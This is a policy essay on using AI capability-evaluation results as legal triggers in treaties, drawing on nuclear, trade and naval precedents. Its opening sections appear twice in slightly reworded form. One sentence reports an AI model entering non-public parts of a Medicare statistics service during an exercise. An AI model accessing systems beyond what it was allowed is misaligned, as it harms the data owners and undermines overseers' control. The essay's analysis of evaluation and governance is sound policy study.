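# AI capability test results as legal triggers in treaties

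## What a capability trigger is and where the idea stands

A capability trigger is an event, named in a treaty, in which an AI model reaches some dangerous level of ability. Once someone establishes that this has happened, a legal effect follows. Suppose two states agree to cap the development of advanced AI. They suspect the cap will become outdated, so one article requires a review conference to meet if any model can carry out an entire network attack, from the first break-in to control of the target network, without human direction.

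The drafters then need a threshold, the level of measured capability at which the article applies. They might set it at taking over a test network in at least three attempts out of ten. A crossing occurs when a model reaches that level, which can happen in a company's data centre without anyone knowing. A determination is the formal finding, by a body or party that the treaty names, that a crossing has occurred. The danger begins at the crossing, but the article takes legal effect only after a determination. It may therefore never take effect because nobody noticed a crossing, or it may take effect because a panel found one that never happened.

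The article in the example is a review clause. It obliges the parties to meet and reconsider the treaty, and the cap stays as it was until they agree on something new. An escape clause would instead let either party suspend or withdraw from some or all of its obligations under stated conditions. A false alarm could then end the treaty, whereas under the review clause it would only take up some diplomats' time. An escape clause would also give a state that already wants to leave a motive to find that the capability threshold had been crossed, and a state whose own company built the model a motive to deny it.

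### How an evaluation produces a score

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. For the network attack, testers would first build a task set, such as twenty simulated company networks, each with real weaknesses and a fixed goal like taking over the central server. A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers put it in a harness, which is software that gives it instructions, a memory of its earlier steps, and tools such as a command line. They fix the number of attempts at each task and set limits on time and computing. A script or a human grader checks each attempt against the goal, and the score is the share of attempts that succeeded. The written rules for all of this are called the test protocol.

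Each of these choices affects the score, sometimes by a lot. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65 per cent for ten attempts and over 99 per cent for fifty. The phrase "can carry out" leaves open whether one success is enough. If it were, the testers' budget would largely determine whether the conference meets.

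Testers can rehearse network attacks on simulated machines, but it is harder to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of capability-based commitments in 2023, discussed that problem in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no expertise some basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to make and release a biological weapon, and compare them with a control group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can approximate it with laboratory work on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn at which steps advice matters most. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Quick tests of that sort were the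 most common kind when Karnofsky wrote the primer.

A model that does badly on such questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, so a low score on these cheap tests is decent evidence that the model has not crossed the threshold. But answering questions is far easier than guiding an amateur through production, so a high score is poor evidence of a crossing. This is awkward for a treaty clause that takes effect only when a model is found to have crossed the threshold.

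Four more terms describe what can go wrong with a score, or what a score can measure.

- **Elicitation** is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing. As the Carnegie Endowment primer warns, a model that seems to lack a capability may display it after different prompting or fine-tuning.
- **Contamination** is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory more than skill, which is why test designers try to keep solutions off the public web.
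- **Saturation** is the state of a test on which the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them.
- **Time horizon** is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

### From company commitments to treaty clauses

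The idea of tying obligations to test results came to treaties through AI companies. The primer for the Carnegie Endowment calls the basic form an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Much of its appeal is that people can sign up without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the protections soon, while those who think it may never come expect to pay for little more than testing. Two governments with different forecasts could plausibly reach an agreement for the same reason.

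By 2024 three companies had published fairly detailed versions, which already differed on a legal question that matters for treaties: whether crossing a threshold has a fixed consequence. OpenAI's framework set consequences in advance, based on rating models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below after protections, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Anthropic's policy at the time linked rising capability thresholds to stricter security and misuse controls, with a commitment to pause if the controls were not ready. Google DeepMind also defined "critical capability levels", but it would decide case by case which protections each level required, so crossing one mostly led to a discussion.

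None of the three companies explained how it had chosen its thresholds, according to Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He calls the X in an if-then commitment a tripwire capability and proposes some criteria for picking one. There should be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm. The protections should be hard enough to need advance preparation, since otherwise developers could simply adopt them now. The potential damage should be very high: a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one above $10 billion. The capability might emerge relatively soon, and its description should be good enough to guide the design of a test. He ends up with six candidates:

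- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software vulnerabilities
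- automating or dramatically accelerating research and development on AI itself

The word "dramatically" in that list is vague enough that two governments could argue about it for years. Karnofsky says he is offering a sketch, and he proposes a partial remedy for vagueness, which he calls limit evals. These are the hardest relevant evaluations that anyone could, in principle, run within a year or so, such as having the model guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to check. He concludes that one should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on it. Lawyers would call this a presumption, and it seems to me the most useful idea in the paper for a treaty drafter because it settles in advance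 who bears the burden of any remaining doubt.

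## What a capability trigger is and where the idea stands

A capability trigger is an event, named in advance in a treaty, in which an AI model reaches some dangerous level of ability. Once someone establishes that this has happened, a legal effect follows. Suppose two states agree to cap the development of advanced AI but suspect the cap will become outdated. They might include an article that requires a review conference if any model can carry out a network attack, from the first break-in to control of the target network, without a human steering it.

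The drafters then need a threshold, the level of measured capability at which the article applies. They might set it at taking over a test network in at least three attempts out of ten. A crossing occurs when a model reaches that level. A determination is the formal finding, by a body or party that the treaty names, that a crossing has occurred. The danger begins with the crossing, but the legal effect begins only with the determination. Either can happen without the other, since a model may cross the threshold in a company's data centre without anyone noticing, or a panel may find a crossing that never took place.

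The article in the example is a review clause. It obliges the parties to meet and reconsider the treaty, and the cap stays unchanged until they agree on something new. The parties could instead have written an escape clause, which would let either of them suspend or withdraw from some or all of its obligations under stated conditions. A false alarm would take up some diplomats' time under the review clause, but it could end the treaty under the escape clause. A state that already wants to leave would also have a motive to conclude that the threshold had been crossed, and a state whose own company built the model would have a motive to deny it.

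### How an evaluation produces a score

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. For the network attack, testers would first build a task set, perhaps twenty simulated company networks, each with realistic weaknesses and a fixed goal such as taking over the central server. A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers put it in a harness, which is software that gives it instructions, a memory of its earlier steps and tools such as a command line. They set the number of attempts at each task and a limit on time and computing power. A script or a human grader then checks each attempt against the goal, and the score is the share of attempts that succeeded. The written rules for all of this are called the test protocol.

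Each of these choices can change the score, sometimes by a lot. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65 per cent for ten attempts and over 99 per cent for fifty. The phrase "can carry out" does not specify whether one success is enough. If it were, whether the conference meets would depend largely on how many attempts the testers' budget allowed.

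Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is harder than testing whether it can help attack a network, which can be rehearsed on simulated machines. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of capability-based commitments in 2023, discussed the weapons case in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined people with no expertise some basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to make and release a biological weapon, and compare them with a control group that has no model. Testers can approximate it with laboratory work on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert act as a future model over a chat channel, to learn at which steps advice matters most. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, and quick tests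 like these were the most common when he wrote.

A model that does badly on such questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but doing well is poor evidence that a model could, because answering questions is far easier than guiding an amateur through production. These inexpensive tests therefore give decent evidence that a model has not crossed the threshold, but a treaty clause that operates only on a positive finding requires evidence that it has.

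Scores can mislead for other reasons too. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. A model that seems to lack a capability may show it when testers do this better. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. A high score may then reflect memory more than skill, so designers try to keep solutions off the public web, as the Carnegie Endowment primer notes. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

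Some evaluators report a model's time horizon instead of a plain success rate. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

### From company commitments to treaty clauses

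AI companies were the first to tie obligations to test results in any detail. The primer for the Carnegie Endowment calls the basic form an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Much of its appeal is that people can sign up without agreeing on how near the danger is. Those who expect the capability soon also expect protections soon, while those who think it may never come expect to do little more than test for it. Two governments with different forecasts could plausibly reach an agreement on the same basis.

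By 2024 three companies had published fairly detailed versions, which differed in how firmly they fixed the consequences of crossing a threshold, a difference that matters to lawyers drafting a treaty. OpenAI's framework rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below after protections, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Anthropic's policy at the time linked rising capability thresholds to stricter security and misuse controls, and committed the company to pause if the controls were not ready. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but left itself free to decide case by case which protections each level called for.

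None of the companies explained how it had chosen its thresholds, according to Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He calls the X in an if-then commitment a tripwire capability and proposes criteria for picking one. There should be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm. The protections should be hard enough to need advance preparation, since otherwise developers could simply adopt them now. The potential damage should be very high: a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one above $10 billion. The capability might emerge relatively soon, and its description should be good enough to guide the design of a test. He ends up with six candidates:

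- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software vulnerabilities
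- automating or dramatically accelerating research and development on AI itself

The word "dramatically" in that list is so vague that two governments could argue about it for years. Karnofsky says he is offering only a sketch, and he proposes a partial remedy he calls limit evals. These are the hardest relevant evaluations that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to check. He therefore thinks one should arguably assume a strong possibility that the capability is there, and act on it. Lawyers would call this a presumption, and it is probably the paper's most useful idea for a treaty drafter because it settles in advance who bears the remaining doubt.

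Karnofsky's primer covers governments as well as companies, allowing for enforcement by regulators and for national and possibly international policies. Similar ideas had come up at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024. Under the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, states would agree in advance to halt dangerous AI training once evaluators judge the risk of losing control too high. Other proposals would limit computing power or a model's perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text), which doesn't require testing for dangerous abilities.

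Under a company framework, one organisation writes the threshold, runs the test, declares the result and bears the consequences. It can use a phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI used for one of its weapons thresholds, because no other party has to agree on what the phrase means. Under a treaty, rival states divide these tasks, and each has reasons to interpret the phrase differently.

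A safety margin is also harder to keep in a treaty. Companies can leave what the Carnegie Endowment primer calls a "buffer" by acting when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly reached it. Treaty drafters can do the same only if they make an easier test the legal threshold. If the treaty covers only complete network attacks, a state whose model can carry out nine-tenths of one can truthfully say that the threshold has not been met.

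### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The visit produced a list of agreed points, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Item seven covers an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets this item beside the White House version, which has nearly the same wording but calls the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology. Neither version sets a capability threshold or requires any testing.

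US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some details of the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the incident channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents.

Unlike a capability trigger, which is meant to operate before something goes wrong, an incident channel operates afterward. It still needs a threshold, and the governments had not published one. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The same article mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one of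 its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, with no evidence of access to individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington should tell Beijing about an incident like that.

The exchange of testing practices comes closer to a trigger. Two states can hardly agree that a model has crossed a threshold unless each accepts the other's way of testing, or a third party's. But sharing methods still falls far short of accepting results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A serious protocol for testing a model's ability to attack networks would probably reveal too much.

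Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". This was a real shift for a president who had resisted AI regulation, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

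Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. The leaders did approve one written declaration in Shenzhen, jointly with Russia, but the commitments described in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) concern nuclear weapons. None of these accounts describes a binding text on AI.

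British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to conclude an AI "pact" at its Manchester summit in November 2027, but few people know what form it would take, according to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

It is harder to determine whether any treaty in force contains a capability trigger. Karnofsky traced most specific tripwire proposals up to late 2024 to voluntary company policies, and the AI items that the United States and China announced in September 2026 do not refer to any existing clause that could serve as a model. This is weak evidence that no obvious model was available, but confirming that no treaty contains such a trigger would require reading the treaties themselves.

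The two states in the example would therefore probably have to draft their article without much precedent from AI. Suppose they have done so, and a test report then shows that a model took over the simulated network in four out of ten attempts. One government takes this as proof that the model could do the same to a real network, while the other sees only ten laboratory runs with a harness that its own engineers would never have approved. Neither can say whether the conference must meet unless the treaty specifies what a test result must prove, to whom, and with what consequence.

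## How a treaty clause turns a fact into a legal effect

The two governments disputing four successes out of ten are having several arguments at once. A carefully drafted clause would let them take these one at a time. It has six parts, and in the example they are:

1. the fact: a model can carry out a whole network attack without human direction
2. the measurement: ten attempts on a simulated network under an agreed test protocol
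3. the level: three successes
4. the finder: a panel, one government, or each government for itself
5. the legal effect: a review conference must meet
6. the route for contesting the finding: a second test, say, or an arbitrator

The drafters first have to decide whether the trigger is the fact that an AI system has a capability or its score on a test. If the trigger is the fact, the score is only evidence, and a government that doubts the result can argue that a real network would have withstood the attack. That argument has no legal force if the trigger is the score, and the conference has to meet even if both governments privately think the test was too easy. When the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, the limit applied to the actual size of an explosion, so each had to infer the size of the other's explosions.

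Older treaties omit some of the six parts, often deliberately, and which parts they omit largely determines how much a measurement can matter.

### Exits that a party judges for itself

The exit clause of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has very few of these parts. Under Article X, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The fact is vague, and the clause sets no measurement or level. The finder is the state that wants to leave. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state which events it has in mind, but the treaty names no body that could reject its reasons.

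Much of this wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) point out that the NPT's drafters took over that treaty's exit clause and added two requirements, notice to the Security Council and a statement of reasons. Both are procedural, so a withdrawing state can meet them even if its stated reasons are wrong.

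North Korea challenged even the procedure for withdrawal. It had announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003, it claimed that the earlier notice period still counted and that it did not have to give new notice. On 12 February, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared North Korea in further non-compliance with its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). As of that account, the parties to the NPT had not issued a statement on the withdrawal itself. They could dispute how North Korea counted the notice period, but North Korea had the right to decide whether the events it cited were extraordinary.

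An AI treaty with a clause like this would give test results political weight but almost no legal weight. A government that wanted to leave could cite a rival model's high score in its statement of reasons, but it could also leave after a low score or without any test. Still, a great power may refuse to sign a treaty on its most important technology unless it can leave on its own judgment, and the duty to give notice and reasons at least allows three months for diplomacy.

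### Escapes that need a showing

Trade law has a much more demanding model. The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Safeguards* lets members temporarily restrict imports of a product to protect a domestic industry, under certain conditions. Under Article 2, a member must first determine that imports have increased in such quantities, and under such conditions, that they cause or threaten serious injury to the industry. Article 4 defines serious injury as a significant overall impairment of the industry's position. A threat must be clearly imminent, and a finding of threat must be based on facts and "not merely on allegation, conjecture or remote possibility".

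The state still makes the determination itself, but its authorities must first hold an investigation in which importers and exporters can present evidence, and then publish their reasoning. They must examine measurable factors: the rate and amount of the increase in imports, market share, sales, production, productivity, use of capacity, profits and employment. They must also show a causal link between the imports and the injury, and they may not blame imports for harm that something else caused at the same time. Other members can challenge the finding through the WTO's dispute settlement system.

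The United States lost a case over its safeguard on wheat gluten, a protein used in baking, because of that last rule about causes. In June 1998 it put a three-year quota on imports after its International Trade Commission found serious injury, and the European Communities complained. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in December 2000 that imports did not have to be the only cause of the injury. But the commission's finding failed because it had not adequately shown that it had separated the harm caused by imports from any harm caused by American producers expanding their own capacity.

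Testers of AI models face a similar problem of attribution. Suppose the model took over the simulated network in four attempts, but an engineer corrected its course in two of them. A clause modelled on Article 4 would require the finder to separate the model's contribution from the engineer's before deciding whether the model had succeeded three times. It would also require a published report, which would be a problem if the details of the attack are dangerous. The agreement lets authorities protect confidential information, but they may ask for a public summary. They may also disregard the information if they find the secrecy unjustified and its owner refuses any disclosure, unless other sources show that it is correct. AI companies would probably object to having their results disregarded, though a treaty body could hardly accept secret test results on trust.

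The WTO agreement also limits what a state gains from a successful finding. The state may restrict imports only as far as necessary to prevent or remedy the injury and help the industry adjust, for up to four years at first and eight in total. Affected exporters may seek compensation and, if none is agreed, may in some circumstances withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value. An AI escape clause could set similar limits. For example, a party facing a rival's newly dangerous model might be allowed to train one defensive system above the cap for a year, with the rest of the treaty still in force.

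Another provision transfers less well to AI. If delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, a member may act on a preliminary determination for up to 200 days, normally by raising a tariff. It refunds the money if the full investigation doesn't support the finding. But if a state trains a more powerful model during a provisional suspension, what it learns can't be undone. For AI, a provisional measure would be safer if it paused training while the testers repeated their tests.

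Review also has drawbacks. By the time of the wheat gluten ruling, the quota had less than six months left. Disputes were also common. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted six early panel reports on the agreement, and parties had appealed all six. Review also requires a working reviewer, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body lost the ability to hear new appeals because the United States had blocked appointments to it.

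If the formal route is too burdensome, governments may go around it. Before the WTO agreement, some governments preferred "voluntary" export restraints on cars, steel and semiconductors to the safeguards that trade rules allowed, according to the Centre for International Law's *WTO Unit 15 Safeguards* (2016). The agreement banned such deals. Similarly, two governments in an AI treaty might quietly stop enforcing the cap and never announce a crossing.

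### Limits that change by themselves

Some clauses take effect on a set date, so they require almost no fact-finding. The NPT required a review conference five years after it entered into force, and another after twenty-five years to decide whether to extend the treaty. At the second conference, on 11 May 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. But a set date does not depend on how fast a technology develops, and five years would be a very long time to wait in AI.

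The Second London Naval Treaty, which the United States, France and Britain signed on 25 March 1936 to limit the size and armament of warships, made one of its limits depend on both an event and a date. Article 4, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, barred any capital ship (in practice, a battleship or battlecruiser) from displacing more than 35,000 tons or carrying a gun with a calibre above 14 inches. The maximum calibre would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to agree to conform to the 14-inch limit before the new treaty entered into force, and no later than 1 April 1937.

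Japan was a party to the Washington treaty and had not signed the new one. The US State Department's *500.A15A5/851a* shows that, before the deadline, American diplomats learned that Britain was about to tell Tokyo that the other main naval powers had accepted 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and to ask whether Japan wanted to be the only one opposed. Japan declined the limit on 27 March 1937, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1937*. The maximum for everybody then became 16 inches, without a conference, notice or any judgment about the consequences for national security.

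The proviso worked because its trigger was diplomatic. It depended on whether Japan had agreed by 1 April, which one letter from Tokyo could settle without anyone measuring a gun. The proviso also let a state outside the treaty loosen an obligation inside it, and Japan did so without losing anything.

An AI treaty could do the same with similar facts. For example, the cap could rise to a second figure already in the text if a named state has not joined by a certain date. Making a test score change the cap automatically would be riskier, because the change would take effect before anyone had checked for contaminated tasks or a broken scoring script, and the parties would need a new agreement to undo it.

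### The escalator clause and Japan's battleships

Article 25 of the same naval treaty, which became known as the escalator clause, contained a second trigger, for oversized ships. If a state that was not a party authorised, constructed or acquired a vessel beyond the treaty's limits, each party could depart from those limits as far as it considered necessary for its national security. It first had to notify the other parties of the nature and extent of the departure and the reasons for it. The parties would then consult to try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notification, each party was free to depart, subject to anything they had agreed in the meantime.

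The clause combines an objective fact, an oversized ship, with a response that each party judges for itself. The size limits were precise, and Article 1 defined how to weigh a ship, which had to be complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition and provisions but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. But the clause did not name anyone to determine whether a ship exceeded them, or set a standard of proof. The treaty's provisions on exchanging information, which covered details as fine as the date each keel was laid, bound only the parties, so the treaty provided no way to establish the fact about ships in foreign yards on which Article 25 depended.

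By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building, or intended to build, battleships and cruisers beyond the limits. One member of Parliament put the battleships at 43,000 tons, while Time reported 46,000. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Tokyo for explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded, and warned that they would otherwise resume their freedom of action, according to Eden's statement in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938* (1938). On 12 February Japan declined to give the information or the assurances, or to discuss future limits on tonnage and guns (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 February 1938*, 1938). It offered instead to discuss limits on the total size of fleets, and complained that the three powers were implying it had violated treaties it had never signed, according to a summary of the reply in Papers Past's *Details Refused*.

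By now the three governments had heard rumours that Japan was building non-conforming ships, and Japan had refused to supply information. The French government told a meeting in London that it had been unable "to ascertain with certainty" that Japan was building such ships, according to a telegram from the American chargé there (Johnson, *500.A15A5 Construction/124*). US Secretary of State Cordell Hull had the same doubt. He wrote in a telegram of 8 March that using Article 25 was open to serious objection because there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a non-conforming ship (Hull, 1938, *500.A15A5 Construction/127*). But he also thought that Japan's refusal to supply information definitely affected American security.

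Hull thought Article 26 would be legally safer. It covered any other change of circumstances that, in a party's own opinion, materially affected its security, so the United States would not have had to prove anything about Japanese ships. However, Article 26 had a smaller effect, because on its wording it released a party only from its declared building programme for the current year and did not mention the limits on size.

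The Americans gave way on the choice of article and suggested wording to cover the missing evidence. Hull's *500.A15A5 Construction/133* proposed citing Japan's refusal to provide information as the reason for escalation, because it left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain used much the same reasoning in its note, published by 1 April. According to the summary in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain had to regard the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them. The United States sent a similar note that also covered guns. France chose not to use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

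The parties added the rule that silence counted as proof after the event, since Article 25 did not include it. This worked because they all accepted the rule and Japan, as an outsider, had no standing to contest it. An AI treaty between rivals could not count on those conditions. It would need to specify in advance what follows if a state refuses to let evaluators test a model. Japanese naval circles defended Japan's refusal by arguing that a weaker navy needs secrecy, and a state that is behind in AI would have much the same excuse.

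The consultations that Article 25 required helped keep an upper limit in place, though a higher one. When they opened on 12 April, the United States wanted no new upper limit. British officials pressed for one, even a high one, and the French feared that having none would encourage building on the continent, Kennedy reported from the embassy in London in *500.A15A5 Construction/154*. On 30 June, around the end of the three months, the three powers signed a protocol that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the maximum calibre at 16 inches. Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the present, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938* (1938).

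The reports were correct that a Japanese ship had crossed the threshold, but they understated its size. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, with a standard displacement of more than 60,000 tons and guns of about 18 inches. The three powers set their new limit far below the ship's actual size.

### If the treaty has no clause

Suppose the two states in the example sign their cap on AI development without any review or escape clause, and a model then shows that it can attack whole networks by itself. A government that wants to be released would have to rely on the general law of treaties. The main text is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, available in an archive of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can use it to leave a treaty, or to suspend it, only under these conditions:

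- the change is fundamental and concerns circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty
- the parties did not foresee it
- those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed

A state cannot use the article to escape a treaty if the treaty establishes a boundary or if the change results from the state's own breach of an obligation owed to another party.

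The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended and later abandoned its share of the works, mainly on environmental grounds, and in 1992 it declared the treaty terminated. It argued, among other things, that circumstances had changed fundamentally because the communist systems had fallen, the project had become less profitable, and environmental knowledge and law had advanced.

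The Court rejected all of these arguments. Political conditions had not been an essential basis of consent to a joint investment in energy, navigation and flood control, and lower profits did not radically transform the parties' remaining obligations. The advances in environmental knowledge and law were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had articles that let the parties take account of them. AWARD's *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project ICJ Judgment (1997)* reports that Hungary was not entitled to suspend or abandon the works, though Slovakia was also in breach for diverting the river on its own. Article 62 remains part of customary law, but states can invoke it only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*.

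A predicted jump in AI capability would be unlikely to pass this test. Two states that cap AI development do so because they expect models to become more dangerous. Companies published thresholds for cyber attack and weapons advice years ago, and these would almost certainly appear in the negotiating record. A government could reply that it foresaw stronger models but not this ability, or not so soon. That reply has some force, since predicting that an ability will arrive some day differs from predicting that it will arrive next spring. But in the Danube judgment, the court found it enough that knowledge of this kind could be expected to develop, without asking whether anyone in 1977 had predicted the particular discoveries of the 1980s.

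Drafters could state in the preamble that the parties consent because no existing model can attack a network without human direction. This would make it easier to show that this fact was an essential basis of consent. But it would also prove that the drafters had considered the possibility of such a model, which would make it harder to call the change unforeseen.

The last condition is no easier to meet. A more dangerous model makes it riskier to keep the cap, but does not change the duty not to train beyond it. A state would have a better case if the treaty obliged each state to supervise all training of dangerous models when only a dozen data centres could do such training, and a new method then let any medium-sized firm do it on office computers. The state's duty would have grown from watching twelve buildings to watching much of its economy, which might count as a radical transformation,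 provided that nobody had foreseen the method.

Even a good claim would move slowly. Under the Vienna Convention, a state must notify the other parties of its claim and normally wait at least three months before acting on it. If one of them objects, they have twelve months to find a solution, after which either side can request conciliation. Appointing the five conciliators can take another four months, and they then have a year to report. Their report could therefore come about 28 months after the objection, and it wouldn't be binding. This procedure may not even be available to the United States and China, the two most obvious parties to an AI treaty, because the United States has never ratified the convention and China joined with a reservation to the article on conciliation.

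A review clause weakens the fallback further, because it is more evidence that the parties foresaw change and provided for it. That is a reason to draft the clause well, since a state that finds it useless will probably have no other recourse.

### When a party sets off its own trigger

If the treaty in the example had an escape clause, either party could withdraw once a model crossed the threshold. When a company in one of the two states built such a model, its government would gain both the most valuable capability the treaty was meant to control and the right to leave. That government would no longer have a motive to deny the crossing, and it might instead want its testers to allow fifty attempts rather than the usual ten.

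The Vienna Convention offers only partial protection. Its rule against profiting from one's own breach applies only if there was a breach, and there is none if the treaty caps computing power and the company reached the threshold through better algorithms while staying under the cap. The rule is also part of Article 62, so it wouldn't automatically limit an escape clause that the parties wrote themselves.

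The naval treaty of 1936 is a better guide, even though its Article 29 declares that none of its provisions shall be a precedent for any future treaty. Only a ship built or acquired by a non-party could trigger the escalator clause. Under Article 26, ships that a party built within the treaty's limits did not count as a change of circumstances. Article 2 banned oversized ships built "by, for or within the jurisdiction of" any party, which covered private shipyards and foreign orders, and Article 22 banned parties from handing their warships to foreign navies. A government therefore could not have an oversized ship built at home for a friendly non-party and cite it as grounds for escalation.

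For AI, the wording about jurisdiction would make a state answerable for models its companies develop, whoever paid for them. The ban on transfers would have to cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they are far easier to send abroad than a battleship. If a company published its weights and a developer in a third country used them to cross the threshold, the treaty should still require tracing the model to its origin.

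The naval drafters' main solution works less well here. A trigger that only outsiders can set off makes sense if the dangerous outsider is a strong power, as Japan was. If the treaty binds the two leading AI states, the first crossing will probably happen in one of them. The drafters could let only the other party invoke the clause. They would also have to change the rule in Article 25 by which one party's notification freed all of them after three months, since it would release the state that had caused the problem as soon as its rival gave notice. A version for the example might read:

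> If a model developed by, for or within the jurisdiction of one party reaches the threshold, that party shall suspend further training of the model. Only the other party may depart from the cap, after ninety days of consultation, and only to the extent and for the time necessary to protect its security.

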